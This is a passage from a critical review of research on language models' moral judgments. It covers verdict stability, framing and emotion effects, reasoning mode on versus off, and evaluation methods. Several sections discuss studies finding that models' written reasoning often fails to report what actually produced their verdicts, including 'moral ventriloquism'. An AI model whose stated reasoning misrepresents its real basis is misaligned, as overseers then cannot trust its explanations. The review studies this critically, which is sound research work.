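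The quality of re-checking didn't predict stability very well either. Gemini found serious re-checking in 50 percent of Claude's traces and 21.5 percent of DeepSeek R1's, but they changed almost the same share of their verdicts (18.3 and 18.7 percent). QwQ-32B, though, had the least serious re-checking, with many interjections of "but wait", and was the least stable, changing 22.9 percent of its verdicts.

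### Emotion and context

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) tested whether adding feelings to 4,678 short descriptions of contested acts from the same forum changed models' judgments. In one version, for example, somebody bought a purebred puppy with joy, and in another with remorse. Seven models rated how acceptable each act was from 1 to 7. Positive emotions raised Qwen-3-8B's ratings by 1.21 points on average and negative ones lowered them by 1.15, but GPT-5.1's ratings moved by only 0.12 and 0.24. Remorse, though a negative emotion, generally raised ratings, which fits the finding that models' judgments shifted against the narrator who expressed no doubt about the tea.

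Saim and Jiang take the shifts as a sign that models differ from people, because four human raters showed no such pattern. Four raters are too few to establish a difference, and their average ratings moved by 0.20 and 0.25 points, about as much as GPT-5.1's. The emotions were also probably relevant to the judgments. One template began with "Out of" and named an emotion as the motive, and many people think an act done out of anger is worse than the same act done out of love.

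Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, avoided this problem by using feelings unrelated to the case. They placed a short passage before each question, on a subject such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. In clear-cut dilemmas, unpleasant passages made Llama-3.2-3B more than 30 percentage points less likely to choose the action that followed the moral rule. Pleasant and neutral passages also made it less likely to do so, which suggests that the extra text itself partly caused the drop. The effects were smaller on 250 posts from the Reddit forum, and GPT-4.1 showed no significant shift in the main comparisons.

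A model that never changed its verdict would also be at fault, because some changes to a case are morally relevant. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) altered cases in ways meant to be morally relevant, such as replacing strangers with the agent's family, describing suffering vividly or spelling out the good that breaking a rule would do. Most of the 22 models they tested became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. The main results come from models with reasoning switched off, and switching it on made little difference.

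In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the family versions had the largest effect, at 12 points. Most models responded most strongly to the spelled-out benefits. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the changes as people did. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B matched people's preferences on only 35 percent of the original dilemmas, yet its responses to vivid suffering were fairly similar to theirs (a rank correlation of 0.61). With so few dilemmas, such correlations are too imprecise to rank the models.

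## The same models with reasoning mode off and on

Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) asked whether better reasoning makes models more utilitarian. They reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, gave more cost–benefit answers to trolley problems than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with four models and found that GPT-4o-mini, which also answers without reasoning first, approved of pulling the lever in 99 percent of its answers. The two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, were more consistent than GPT-4o across four wordings of the lever question. They were less consistent on the question about pushing someone in front of the trolley. o3-mini approved of the push in 2 percent of its answers to one wording and 71 percent to another.

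Any two models differ in more than whether they reason, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. It is better to ask one model the same questions with its reasoning mode off and then on. Madur did this in April 2026 with five models, most of which now have successors.

The 100 scenarios included 15 trolley problems and similar dilemmas, 25 cases about values such as fairness and loyalty, and 10 current controversies such as autonomous weapons. The rest were 10 pairs of paraphrases and 10 sets of three that varied details such as a person's race, age or occupation. Each model answered every scenario three times in each setting, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. The prompt always asked for the verdict before a justification of two or three sentences, so the verdicts with reasoning off were immediate judgments.

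The paper is a preprint by a single author, who also wrote the scenarios. No independent panel checked them, so some paraphrases may have changed the meaning of the original.

### How many verdicts changed

Reasoning made almost no difference to how much the five models agreed overall. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.78 without reasoning and 0.79 with it. Reasoning also changed few of the models' individual verdicts.

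| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts changed (%) | Self-named theory changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9 | 15 |

Some of these changes are probably noise. Within a single setting, a model's three verdicts disagreed on between 0 and 7 of the 100 scenarios. With 7 such disagreements, two sets of majority verdicts from the same setting should differ on fewer than 5 scenarios. Noise could explain every change in Claude or Gemini, but probably not all of the changes in DeepSeek or Qwen.

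The last column refers to the ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, that the model named as the basis for its answer. Madur concludes that reasoning changes this label more often than the verdict. However, the labels also varied more than the verdicts when the reasoning setting stayed the same, on 4 to 22 scenarios, and the model had six labels to choose from. The difference between the two columns is therefore weaker evidence about reasoning than it looks.

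The amount of reasoning varied widely between models. Claude averaged only 33 tokens, about one sentence, so its single changed verdict tells us little about the effect of longer reasoning. Gemini's reasoning was never fully off, which may have made its two settings more alike. The two models that reasoned most also changed the most verdicts, but GPT-5.5 changed more than Gemini with less than a sixth of the tokens. To find out whether the amount matters, an experimenter would have to vary it within one model, as Huang did in the study of yes–no answers.

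Most of the changed verdicts were on scenarios where the models disagreed. Without reasoning, all five models gave the same verdict on 79 scenarios and disagreed on the other 21. Madur's figures imply that 25 verdicts changed, only four of them on the 79 scenarios. That is about 1 percent of the verdicts on those scenarios, compared with about 20 percent on the disputed ones. This fits Huang's finding that a model's answer is much easier to change when the model is almost evenly split between two courses of action.

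### Scenarios chosen because the models disagreed

The 21 disputed scenarios included pushing the stranger off the footbridge, burning a flag and eating human flesh by consent. Of the 10 possible pairs among the five models, an average of 5.4 agreed on these scenarios without reasoning and 6.7 with it. Madur reports this as a modest sign that reasoning reduces disagreement in hard cases. The result (*p* = 0.026) would not be significant after correcting for the roughly 20 comparisons in the paper. Alpha on these scenarios rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the confidence interval for the difference, −0.05 to 0.36, includes zero.

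A more serious problem is that Madur selected these scenarios because the models disagreed about them. Suppose each of five models gives the same answer to a question nine times out of ten. Sometimes one model will give a different answer by chance, and the question will count as disputed. The next time, that model will probably give the same answer as the others. Agreement on disputed questions would therefore tend to rise by chance alone, while agreement on unanimous questions could only fall.

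About 15 of the 21 disputed scenarios in Madur's data had a single dissenter. This follows from the average of 5.4 agreeing pairs, since a 4–1 split leaves six and a 3–2 split leaves four. Madur mistakenly says that the disagreements were typically not single outliers. Agreement did fall on the 79 unanimous scenarios, where one model dissented on each of four after reasoning.

Selecting the scenarios disputed with reasoning, instead of those disputed without it, would have made reasoning appear to reduce agreement. Agreement rose on 10 of the 21 scenarios disputed without reasoning and fell on four, and only two combinations of splits fit those counts and the averages. They imply that 18 or 19 of the 100 scenarios were disputed with reasoning. On those scenarios, an average of about 6.2 or 6.3 pairs of models agreed without reasoning, compared with 5.2 or 5.5 with it.

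The fair comparison uses all 100 scenarios. About 904 of the 1,000 pairs of verdicts agreed when reasoning was off and 914 when it was on, which is hardly any difference.

A second run without reasoning would show how much agreement on the 21 scenarios rises by chance. It would add little time or expense, since Madur's whole experiment took about an hour and cost about $30. Runs with reasoning off and on should also alternate, because a model's behaviour can change over time. Himmelreich asked one fixed version of GPT-4o the same trolley question on 5 March 2026 and again nine days later, and its share of "yes" answers fell from 30 to 14 percent. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or other software around the model. If the second batch had used a reasoning mode, an experimenter could easily have attributed the drop to reasoning.

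Even a real increase in agreement would not show that the verdicts had become more accurate. Without reasoning, Gemini was the only one of Madur's models to permit the push. If it had given the same verdict as the others, agreeing pairs on that case would have risen from six to ten, but accuracy would have improved only if the push is wrong. The models learned from similar texts, so they may share the same mistakes.

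### Paraphrases and personal details

Madur's other tests kept the model the same and varied the question. Without reasoning, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen gave matching verdicts on all 10 pairs of paraphrases, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini did so on nine. With reasoning, Claude and DeepSeek also dropped to nine. Madur takes these results as evidence that the models are highly robust to paraphrase.

Ten pairs are too few to show that a model's verdicts are robust to paraphrasing. A model that flipped its verdict on 26 percent of pairs would still show no flips in a set of 10 about 5 percent of the time. A perfect score is therefore compatible, at the 95 percent level, with any flip rate up to about 26 percent, and most people would not call a model with a rate that high robust.

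The test of personal details gave the result most favourable to reasoning. Madur counted a set of three variants as inconsistent if their verdicts differed. With reasoning on, the number of inconsistent sets fell from three to one for DeepSeek, and from two to one each for GPT-5.5 and Qwen. Claude and Gemini each had one in both settings. Madur therefore recommends reasoning mode for uses where fairness matters.

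Across the five models, the number of inconsistent sets fell from nine out of 50 to five. Even if no set became newly inconsistent, four changes would all be toward consistency by chance one time in 16. The number of inconsistent paraphrase pairs rose from two out of 50 to four. Neither change is large enough to support a recommendation.

Some of the differences between variants may also be morally relevant, such as how badly a parent who steals food needs it. If reasoning led a model to treat a hungry family and a well-paid professional alike, its score would improve even though its judgment would probably be worse. A better test would separate details that should make no difference, such as race in a case about theft, from those that might.

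### Other comparisons within one model

*Pull or Not to Pull?* (August 2025) noted that few studies had systematically compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. Several studies have since done so, and they also help distinguish between the possible effects of reasoning.

Reasoning mode makes a model produce more text before its verdict, and the extra text might affect the verdict regardless of its content. An experiment in *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) controlled for this. Models chose how to act in scenarios that pressured them to go against their own moral judgments. Before choosing, a model used up to 512 tokens either to reason about what was at stake or to restate the situation in detail without evaluating it. In the two models that had been acting against their judgments, reasoning brought the choices closer to those judgments than restating did.

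One of the two, OLMo-3-Instruct, finished its reasoning within the limit only 8 percent of the time, so the experimenters usually had to cut it off and make it choose. After this interrupted reasoning, it was still about 11 percentage points less likely to choose the option it judged wrong than after a restatement cut off in the same way. Naming the relevant moral norm produced about a third of the effect of reasoning, though the estimate is rough (18 to 64 percent). In one model, 64 tokens of reasoning were enough to lower the probability of choosing the option it judged wrong by about 20 points.

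This is better evidence than Madur's that the content of the reasoning matters. But it concerns whether models act on their judgments, and acting on a mistaken judgment is not an improvement. Reasoning also made these choices less common when the experimenters removed the pressure, so it did more than help models resist pressure.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found that reasoning can change models' answers to one moral question but not to another about the same case. Two patients need the same kidney, and one has damaged his health by drinking, taking drugs, smoking or eating badly. Models rated from 1 to 5 how responsible he was for the behaviour, for the disease and for missing out on the kidney. Five of the seven models tested with reasoning off and on gave higher ratings with it on. Ratings rose by an average of more than 0.7 points in Claude Haiku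 and DeepSeek Flash, while those of Claude Opus and Gemini Flash-Lite barely changed or fell slightly.

These increases brought most of the models closer to human participants, who also held the patient responsible. When people had to allocate the kidney, 68 percent gave it to the patient with healthy habits. The models mostly preferred to decide at random with reasoning off and on, and reasoning, if anything, strengthened this preference. Whether reasoning appears to make models judge more like people therefore depends on whether a study measures responsibility or allocation.

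(Across all 19 configurations in the study, those with reasoning gave the kidney to the healthier-living patient 9.4 percent of the time and those without it 24.7 percent. The two groups contain partly different models, so the gap doesn't measure what reasoning did.)

Hosseini and colleagues infer that the preference for chance reflects a stable commitment to equal treatment, not shallow processing. The preference was stable with reasoning mode off and on, but a habit from training could also persist when a model reasons. The researchers rightly avoid treating the human answers as correct, since there is no consensus that patients who harmed their own health should have a weaker claim to treatment.

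### Reasoning and negated questions

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, tested stability more directly. They put 14 dilemmas to 23 models in four forms, including "should" and "should not", and converted each answer into support for or opposition to the same action. Their index is the gap between the highest and lowest rates of support across the four forms. A model scores zero if it always supports an action or always opposes it.

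The table gives the index in percentage points, by subject area, for versions of Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2 with and without reasoning.

| Subject | Grok, no reasoning | Grok, reasoning | Kimi, no reasoning | Kimi, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 100 | 62 | 38 | 47 |
| Medicine | 10 | 12 | 25 | 12 |
| Education | 50 | 0 | 43 | 43 |
| Business | 77 | 23 | 42 | 42 |
| Science | 50 | 2 | 60 | 27 |
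| War | 0 | 57 | 58 | 15 |
| Law | 50 | 5 | 5 | 40 |

With reasoning on, the simple average fell from 48 to 23 points in Grok and from 39 to 32 in Kimi. Reasoning therefore helped overall, as it did with most of the large biases in Huang's study, but it made Grok much less stable on questions about war and Kimi much less stable on questions about law. Each subject had only two dilemmas, so these exceptions may not hold for other questions about war or law.

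The Kimi comparison is also less controlled, because Kimi's developer released the two versions as separate models. Every model also received an instruction to think through the ethics first, so some of the answers given without reasoning mode may have followed some deliberation.

The index also counts some consistent answers as unstable, which affects the comparison. A person who thinks an action is optional can consistently deny both that someone should do it and that they should not. Elkins and Chun would count the first denial as opposition and the second as support, so a model that always denied both would get the maximum instability score. Reasoning might therefore raise the score by making a model more likely to treat an action as permissible but not required. Agreeing with both statements is clearly contradictory, so counting those cases separately would give better evidence of instability.

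### Framing in smaller models

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Framing Matters* that reasoning made models much more susceptible to framing. They rewrote moral, medical, legal and social dilemmas to emphasise particular values, to stress short-term or long-term consequences, or to make an option more vivid. The models they tested, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, are small and have no reasoning mode, so they prompted for a rationale before the answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, 32 percent of answers changed between the original and rewritten dilemmas without the rationale, and 58 percent changed with it.

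Deliberation probably did not cause this. The models had only 150 tokens for their response, and an instruction to evaluate the options objectively, without any rationale, raised Qwen's flip rate almost as much, to 53 percent. A model that chose between two options at random would flip about half the time. Both prompts therefore seem to have disrupted the model's answers generally, and the result provides little evidence about current models with longer reasoning.

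As a baseline for the flip rates without these prompts, the researchers paraphrased the dilemmas, and 11 to 23 percent of verdicts flipped, depending on the model and the set of dilemmas. Emphasising values flipped clearly more verdicts than paraphrasing did (36 to 47 percent, against 18 to 22 percent), but making an option vivid did not.

Not all of the rewritten dilemmas kept the same facts. In one, sacrificing a child could prevent a disaster that might end civilisation. The version that emphasises security calls the sacrifice "the one action that will prevent it", which rules out alternatives that the original left open. Whether alternatives exist surely affects whether the sacrifice is permissible. Hwang and colleagues give this as an example of a rewrite that received the highest possible quality score.

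They also propose VALIGN, a three-part method for reducing framing effects. The system prompt tells the model to step back from the presentation and let its core values guide it. The method then shifts the model's internal activity in a direction taken from its own description of its values, and removes the components that vary most with vividness and time horizon. The table gives flip rates, in percent, for the full method and for a general instruction about values in the system prompt.

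| Model | No intervention | Instruction only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.6 | 20.8 | 13.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.9 | 21.0 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.3 | 22.0 | 21.1 |

The instruction alone produced nearly all of the improvement in Qwen, about half in Llama and little in Mistral. In Llama and Mistral, it helped only when it was in the system prompt, and placing it just before or after the dilemma slightly increased their flip rates. The rest of the method requires access to a model's internal activity, which companies don't give to their chatbot users.

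Fewer flips would not make the verdicts more accurate if the method also removed relevant information. The components it removes include those that respond to urgency, which is often a good reason to treat one patient before another. A model that ignored whether a patient needs surgery today or can wait for months would be more stable on this test but worse at triage.

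## Whether the stated reasons produce the verdict

Suppose someone's immediate answers to a set of yes-or-no moral questions are right 70 percent of the time. If she then writes a careful paragraph supporting each answer but doesn't change any of the answers, they are still right 70 percent of the time. Reasoning can raise accuracy only by changing wrong answers to right ones, so the gain can't exceed the share of answers that change. In Madur's experiment, turning on reasoning mode changed between 1 and 9 percent of each model's verdicts, so it could have raised or lowered accuracy on those scenarios by at most 9 percentage points.

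When a verdict comes with reasons, one can make three separate claims about them.

1. The text influences the verdict, so a different text could have led to a different verdict.
2. The text reports what produced the verdict.
3. The text contains good reasons.

A model might tend to favour whichever option comes first. If it is asked whether a doctor should tell a patient how ill she is, and "tell her" comes first, it might write a paragraph about the patient's right to know and then choose "tell her". The paragraph contains a good reason and may have influenced the verdict, since a paragraph about sparing her distress might have led to the other answer. But it doesn't report what produced the verdict, because it leaves out the order of the options.

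### Moral dumbfounding

In 2001 the psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed that people mostly reach moral judgments by intuition and construct reasons for them afterwards. His account gives reasoning a smaller role than Greene's dual-process account does. If Haidt is right, the reasons people give usually did not influence their verdicts and do not describe what did.

The best-known evidence comes from interviews about the incest story that Paxton, Ungar and Greene also used. Haidt and his colleagues wrote the story so that nobody came to harm, and the interviewer challenged each reason that participants gave for condemning it. Someone who mentioned birth defects, for example, could be reminded that the siblings used contraception. According to Stanley et al. (2019), 20 percent of participants said at first that the siblings' behaviour was OK, and only 32 percent said so after participants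 had failed to justify condemning it. Haidt uses the term "moral dumbfounding" for cases where people keep a verdict they can't defend. Researchers have reported similar effects for other taboos, such as eating a pet dog.

If their stated reasons had produced their verdicts, participants should have dropped the verdicts when the reasons were refuted, but most did not. Still, the rise from 20 to 32 percent means that at least 12 of every 80 people who first condemned the siblings changed their minds. In Paxton and his colleagues' experiment, a strong argument also made people more lenient when they had time to think. Verdicts on this story therefore depend partly on reasons.

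Haidt and Bjorklund (2008) described a second study, in which some participants did an attention task during the interview. The task made dumbfounding more common but changed neither people's judgments nor how easily they were persuaded. This is better evidence for Haidt's view than the interviews alone, because the task interfered with people's ability to give reasons without changing their verdicts. It also fits Rehren's finding that mental load hardly affects verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas. However, the original interviews come from an unpublished manuscript, and *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes, questions whether anyone should rely on them, though it also cites a 2023 study by McHugh and colleagues as further evidence that mental load increases dumbfounding.

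Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) argued in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, against the standard reading of the story, that participants had reasons for their verdicts that the experimenters had discounted. The story implies that no harm resulted, but readers don't have to believe it. Even if no harm resulted, the siblings couldn't have known that beforehand, so they may still have taken a wrongful risk, like a drunk driver who gets home safely.

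When Royzman and colleagues tried to replicate dumbfounding, only three of the 14 participants without supporting reasons disapproved. Condemnation without reasons may therefore be rare, which counts against dumbfounding but less against Haidt's claim that intuition comes before reasoning. If people condemn the siblings by intuition and then look for reasons, those who disapprove will usually have found some, so most people without reasons will be ones who didn't disapprove.

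Whether people are dumbfounded may also depend on what the interviewer asks. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were dumbfounded less often when justifying a judgment of the person than when justifying a judgment of the act. They attribute this partly to how much a harmless but offensive act reveals about someone. A participant may think the siblings' behaviour shows something wrong with them and be unable to give reasons only because the interviewer keeps asking about the act. Another may say "not OK" just to report what most people think.

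Even a genuine case of dumbfounding would not show that the verdict was unreliable, because people can be right before they can say why, as Railton's experienced nurse is.

### Defending the opposite opinion

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a magic trick to test whether people's explanations match the opinions they are supposed to explain. They approached 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated statements of general principle, and the rest rated statements about current issues in Sweden, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

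The survey was on a clipboard, with some of the first page's statements on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed reversed versions of the statements underneath. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. Participants then read aloud and explained three of their answers, two of which were reversed.

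Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. The researchers counted a reversal as noticed even if the participant only said afterwards that something had felt wrong. Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for this failure to notice that a choice has been switched. Three raters judged which side each explanation supported, without seeing the original rating. Based on their unanimous judgments, 53 percent of participants argued for the opposite of their original opinion at least once.

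The unnoticed reversals moved participants' opinions by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, so the participants weren't simply indifferent. People were more likely to notice when they had agreed or disagreed strongly, but they still missed 31 percent of the reversals of the most extreme ratings. Those who said they generally held strong moral opinions were no more likely to notice.

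The reasons people gave for a reversed opinion can't have produced their original rating, because those reasons supported the other side. They sounded no less sincere than the reasons given for unaltered answers. Raters' estimates of people's opinions correlated at 0.71 with the reversed ratings, compared with 0.59 for unaltered answers. A listener therefore couldn't tell from an explanation whether it reported what had produced the answer.

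This is strong evidence that people's explanations can misreport the reasons for their ratings, but weaker evidence that reasons had no influence on the original ratings. A participant might have thought carefully about surveillance, marked her answer, and then trusted the paper over her memory when the experimenter asked her to explain it. Hall and colleagues also see a problem for Haidt, because the reversed opinion should have felt wrong to people if they had answered from a gut feeling. The arguments people gave may also have been good, since there are good arguments on both sides of questions like government surveillance.

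Reasons that played no part in one verdict may still influence later ones. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that people in choice blindness experiments can come to prefer the option they originally rejected. If moral opinions change in the same way, asking people to explain their answers could make their later answers more consistent with the explanation, whether or not it was true.

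### Replacing a model's reasoning

If a language model's developer has released its weights, an experimenter can fairly easily replace the model's reasoning with someone else's just before the verdict, which is impossible with a person. *MoReBench* (October 2025), a collection of 1,000 moral scenarios for testing models, includes an experiment of this kind. It used 30 cases with two possible actions each, and experts in moral philosophy had written about 500 words of high-quality reasoning in favour of each action.

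1. The model reasons for itself and chooses an action.
2. The experimenters replace its reasoning with an expert's reasoning for the same action, and the model chooses again.
3. They replace it with an expert's reasoning for the other action, and the model chooses again.

The second step shows how often a choice changes just because the text is unfamiliar. The table gives the percentage of choices that differed from the model's own, averaged over five trials.

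| Model | Expert reasoning for its choice | Expert reasoning against its choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.3 | 84.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 9.6 | 92.3 |

(The paper's table of results labels the second model GPT-5-mini. Its description of the method names Qwen, which is more plausible because the experiment required open weights.)

The results are clear evidence that the text influences the verdict. They are compatible with Madur's finding that reasoning mode rarely changes a verdict, because a model's own reasoning usually supports the answer it would have given immediately. The verdict can therefore depend heavily on the text and still match the immediate answer. However, the cases were ones on which experts could argue well for either side. Inserted text might have much less effect on a question such as whether to torture someone for fun.

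It is less clear that the models responded to the reasons. An essay in favour of the second action normally makes its conclusion obvious, so a model could copy the conclusion without weighing the argument. Experimenters could check this by removing any sentence that states the verdict, or by inserting bad arguments for the other side. The experts had already written weak and middling reasoning for one action in each of the 30 cases. If weak reasoning changed the choice as often as strong reasoning did, the models would be adopting the text's conclusion regardless of the quality of its argument. *Principled Under Pressure* provides better evidence that content matters, because it compares reasoning with restatement.

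*MoReBench* concludes that the models' reasoning is "likely faithful". That goes too far if it means that the reasoning reports what produced the verdict, because a text can strongly influence a verdict and still be a poor guide to its causes. The model in the earlier example, which favours the first option, would probably also change its answer if someone replaced its paragraph about the right to know. According to *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often fails to reflect how they reach their answers, yet inserted reasoning swayed an updated version of R1 more than any other model tested.

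As further evidence of faithfulness, *MoReBench* reports a correlation of 0.47 across 14 models between the quality of their reasoning and the quality of their final answers, after adjusting for length. The correlation was not statistically significant. Even a strong correlation would show little about faithfulness, because a model that writes well about ethics will tend to do so in both its reasoning and its final answers, whatever determines its verdicts.

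A final answer may also include reasons that were absent from the model's reasoning. GPT-oss-120B scored 50.8 for its reasoning and 69.9 for its final answers, which were almost five times as long and so had room for more considerations. If a model settles on a verdict while it reasons, considerations that first appear in the final answer can't have affected that verdict.

### Similar reasoning, different verdicts

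If a verdict depends only on the reasoning, the same reasoning should always lead to the same verdict. Li, Kang and De Bie provide a rough test of this in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (January 2026). They gave nine models everyday conflicts in English and in Chinese, with instructions to reason in one language or the other. In one story, wealthy parents refused to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she took a paternity test. The same model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese.

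The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3-235B, Ernie 4.5, GLM-4.6, Grok 4, Magistral Medium, Nemotron Nano 9B and GPT-oss-20B. On 847 posts from the Reddit forum, changing the language of the reasoning shifted the share of verdicts that blamed the narrator by an average of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 points for changing the language of the story. This is further evidence that the written reasoning influences the verdict, although the instruction itself could have had an effect, because it told the model to be a native speaker of the language, not just to write in it.

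Li and colleagues then paired responses from eight models so that only the reasoning language differed within each pair, and used software to measure how similar the two texts were in meaning.

| Pairs of responses | Number of pairs | Verdict differed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13,017 | 19.3 |
| Quarter with the most similar reasoning | 3,255 | 14.5 |
| Similar reasoning and similar explanations | 1,092 | 2.9 |

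The middle row is the most informative. Even when a model's reasoning in the two languages was about as similar as it ever was, the verdict differed in about one pair in seven. Li and colleagues infer that some of the differences come from the content of the reasoning and others from something at the stage where the model produces its answer. The last row is less surprising, because the explanation came with the verdict, and two explanations that defend opposite verdicts are unlikely to be very similar.

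A simpler explanation for the 14.5 percent is that the verdicts may have followed the reasoning, but the similarity measure missed differences in it. "She should have asked first, but he was rude" and "He was rude, but she should have asked first" contain the same considerations and point to opposite verdicts, which a measure of general similarity could easily miss. Some models also often ignored the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story. Ernie followed it for only 37 percent of the Reddit posts. Two texts in the same language probably look more alike, so the most similar quarter may contain many pairs in which the reasoning language never changed. Any difference in verdict within those pairs would have come from the instruction or from noise. The researchers did not repeat identical prompts to measure the noise.

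The study is more informative about whether the reasoning reports what produced the verdict. Models tended to be more lenient when they reasoned in Chinese. Reasoning about the parents' obligations presumably doesn't include the language as a reason for supporting them, so it omits part of the cause. Experimenters could test this directly by changing an irrelevant factor, picking out the verdicts that change with it, and checking whether the reasoning ever mentions it.

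### Mature language and good reasons

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* reported in March 2026 that some models' justifications don't match their choices. It scored more than 600 responses from 13 models on Kohlberg's scale of moral development, which runs from avoiding punishment (stage 1) to universal ethical principles (stage 6). About 86 percent were at stages 5 and 6, whereas most adults reason at lower stages. But some models gave these principled justifications for choices that the researchers considered more typical of stages 3 and 4, which concern social expectations and rules. This mismatch was largest in GPT-oss-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B. The paper calls the general pattern "moral ventriloquism", because the models seem to have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds without learning to reason that way.

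Justifications and choices were fairly strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the mismatch concerns a minority of models. It is also doubtful that a choice can belong to a stage, because Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons people give, and people can give reasons of any stage for the same act. The study treats breaking a rule as the principled choice, but someone who tells a patient the truth out of respect for her autonomy both follows a rule and acts on a principle. A difference in stage therefore doesn't show that a model's reasons failed to produce its choice. The clearest evidence of that would be a model that argues for one action and then chooses the other.

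The finding is more useful as a warning against judging reasons by their style. The models' choices varied considerably between dilemmas, while the stage of their justifications hardly changed, so an appeal to human dignity is of little help in predicting the verdict. The theory a model names is no more helpful, since Madur's models sometimes named a different theory while giving the same verdict.

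*MoReBench* is a much better test of whether a text contains good reasons, because it judges content more directly. Its experts wrote at least 20 criteria for each scenario, such as whether the reasoning considers the patients who will rely on a mental health chatbot. To check that the criteria didn't favour one conclusion, the researchers scored the experts' own reasoning for both actions in the 30 cases. The averages were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. The scoring seems fair to both sides, but if each case has one right answer, half of the experts' texts reached the wrong one, so a model could match their scores and still give the wrong verdict every time.

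## How to test moral answers that vary

The best way to test a model's moral answers depends on what the researcher wants to learn. To find out which course of action the model favours, the researcher should cancel out the effects of wording and format. Those effects should stay in the test if the aim is to predict how the model will behave when ordinary people ask it for advice, because users will encounter them too. Measuring accuracy requires cases where there are independent grounds for judging one answer correct.

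Medical triage, in which staff sort patients by how urgently they need treatment, includes some cases with settled answers. *Medical triage as an AI ethics benchmark* used triage to test several older models, including GPT-4 and Claude Haiku. All the models except Mistral consistently did better than random guessing, even with adversarial prompts. They did best with neutral wording, and prompts that emphasised a particular moral principle lowered their scores. So a model's accuracy depends on the prompt even when the answer is settled. Proprietary models more often erred by giving too much care, while open-source models more often gave too little, which is the more serious error according to the paper.

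People mostly want moral advice on questions that have no settled answer. A model that follows triage rules well may still give poor advice about whether to tell a friend that her husband is having an affair.

### Right answers and relevant reasons

A model can also give the right answer for a bad reason. *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas et al., 2026, *Nature*) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if its answers are morally appropriate, and it is competent if it gives those answers because of morally relevant considerations. A university news article based on an interview with the philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote the paper, illustrates the difference with lies (UAB Reporter, 2026). Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not if the lie protects a surprise party, and it makes no difference whether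 the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent judge's verdict should therefore take into account whether the lie protects a surprise party and ignore the day of the week.

Haas and colleagues propose test questions with many features, some relevant and some not, that a tester can swap in and out. They also want new questions, because models' training data includes the standard ones and experts' commentary on them. One of their own questions describes a bizarre family relationship resulting from artificial insemination, a case unlikely to appear in a textbook.

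They argue that competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". This is plausible, since nobody can test every case in advance, and a model that responds to the relevant features is more likely to answer well in untested cases. But swapping features measures only the model's answers. A model could pass by having learned which features usually matter, without what May would call understanding. That difference matters to someone who relies on the model's advice only where the learned pattern fails, which is a good reason to include unfamiliar cases.

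The proposal also requires agreement about which features are relevant, and cultures disagree about some of them. Haas and colleagues suggest that the world may need a joint effort to develop tests for particular cultures. According to Wasson and colleagues, Haas and colleagues also think that a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments instead of a single consistent one. A tester therefore has to decide beforehand which variation is acceptable. For example, it may be sensible for a model's advice about eating pork to change with the user's religion, but it should not change with the order of the options.

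Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar make a similar criticism of existing tests in *Beyond Verdicts*. They surveyed 69 papers on evaluating models' moral abilities and concluded that the field puts too much weight on whether verdicts match a supposedly true answer. They would rather test whether the model's reasoning is reasonable and consistent. This requires no answer key, but consistent and reasonable-sounding arguments can support a wrong verdict, so it can't replace tests of accuracy where settled cases exist.

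### What developers want from their models

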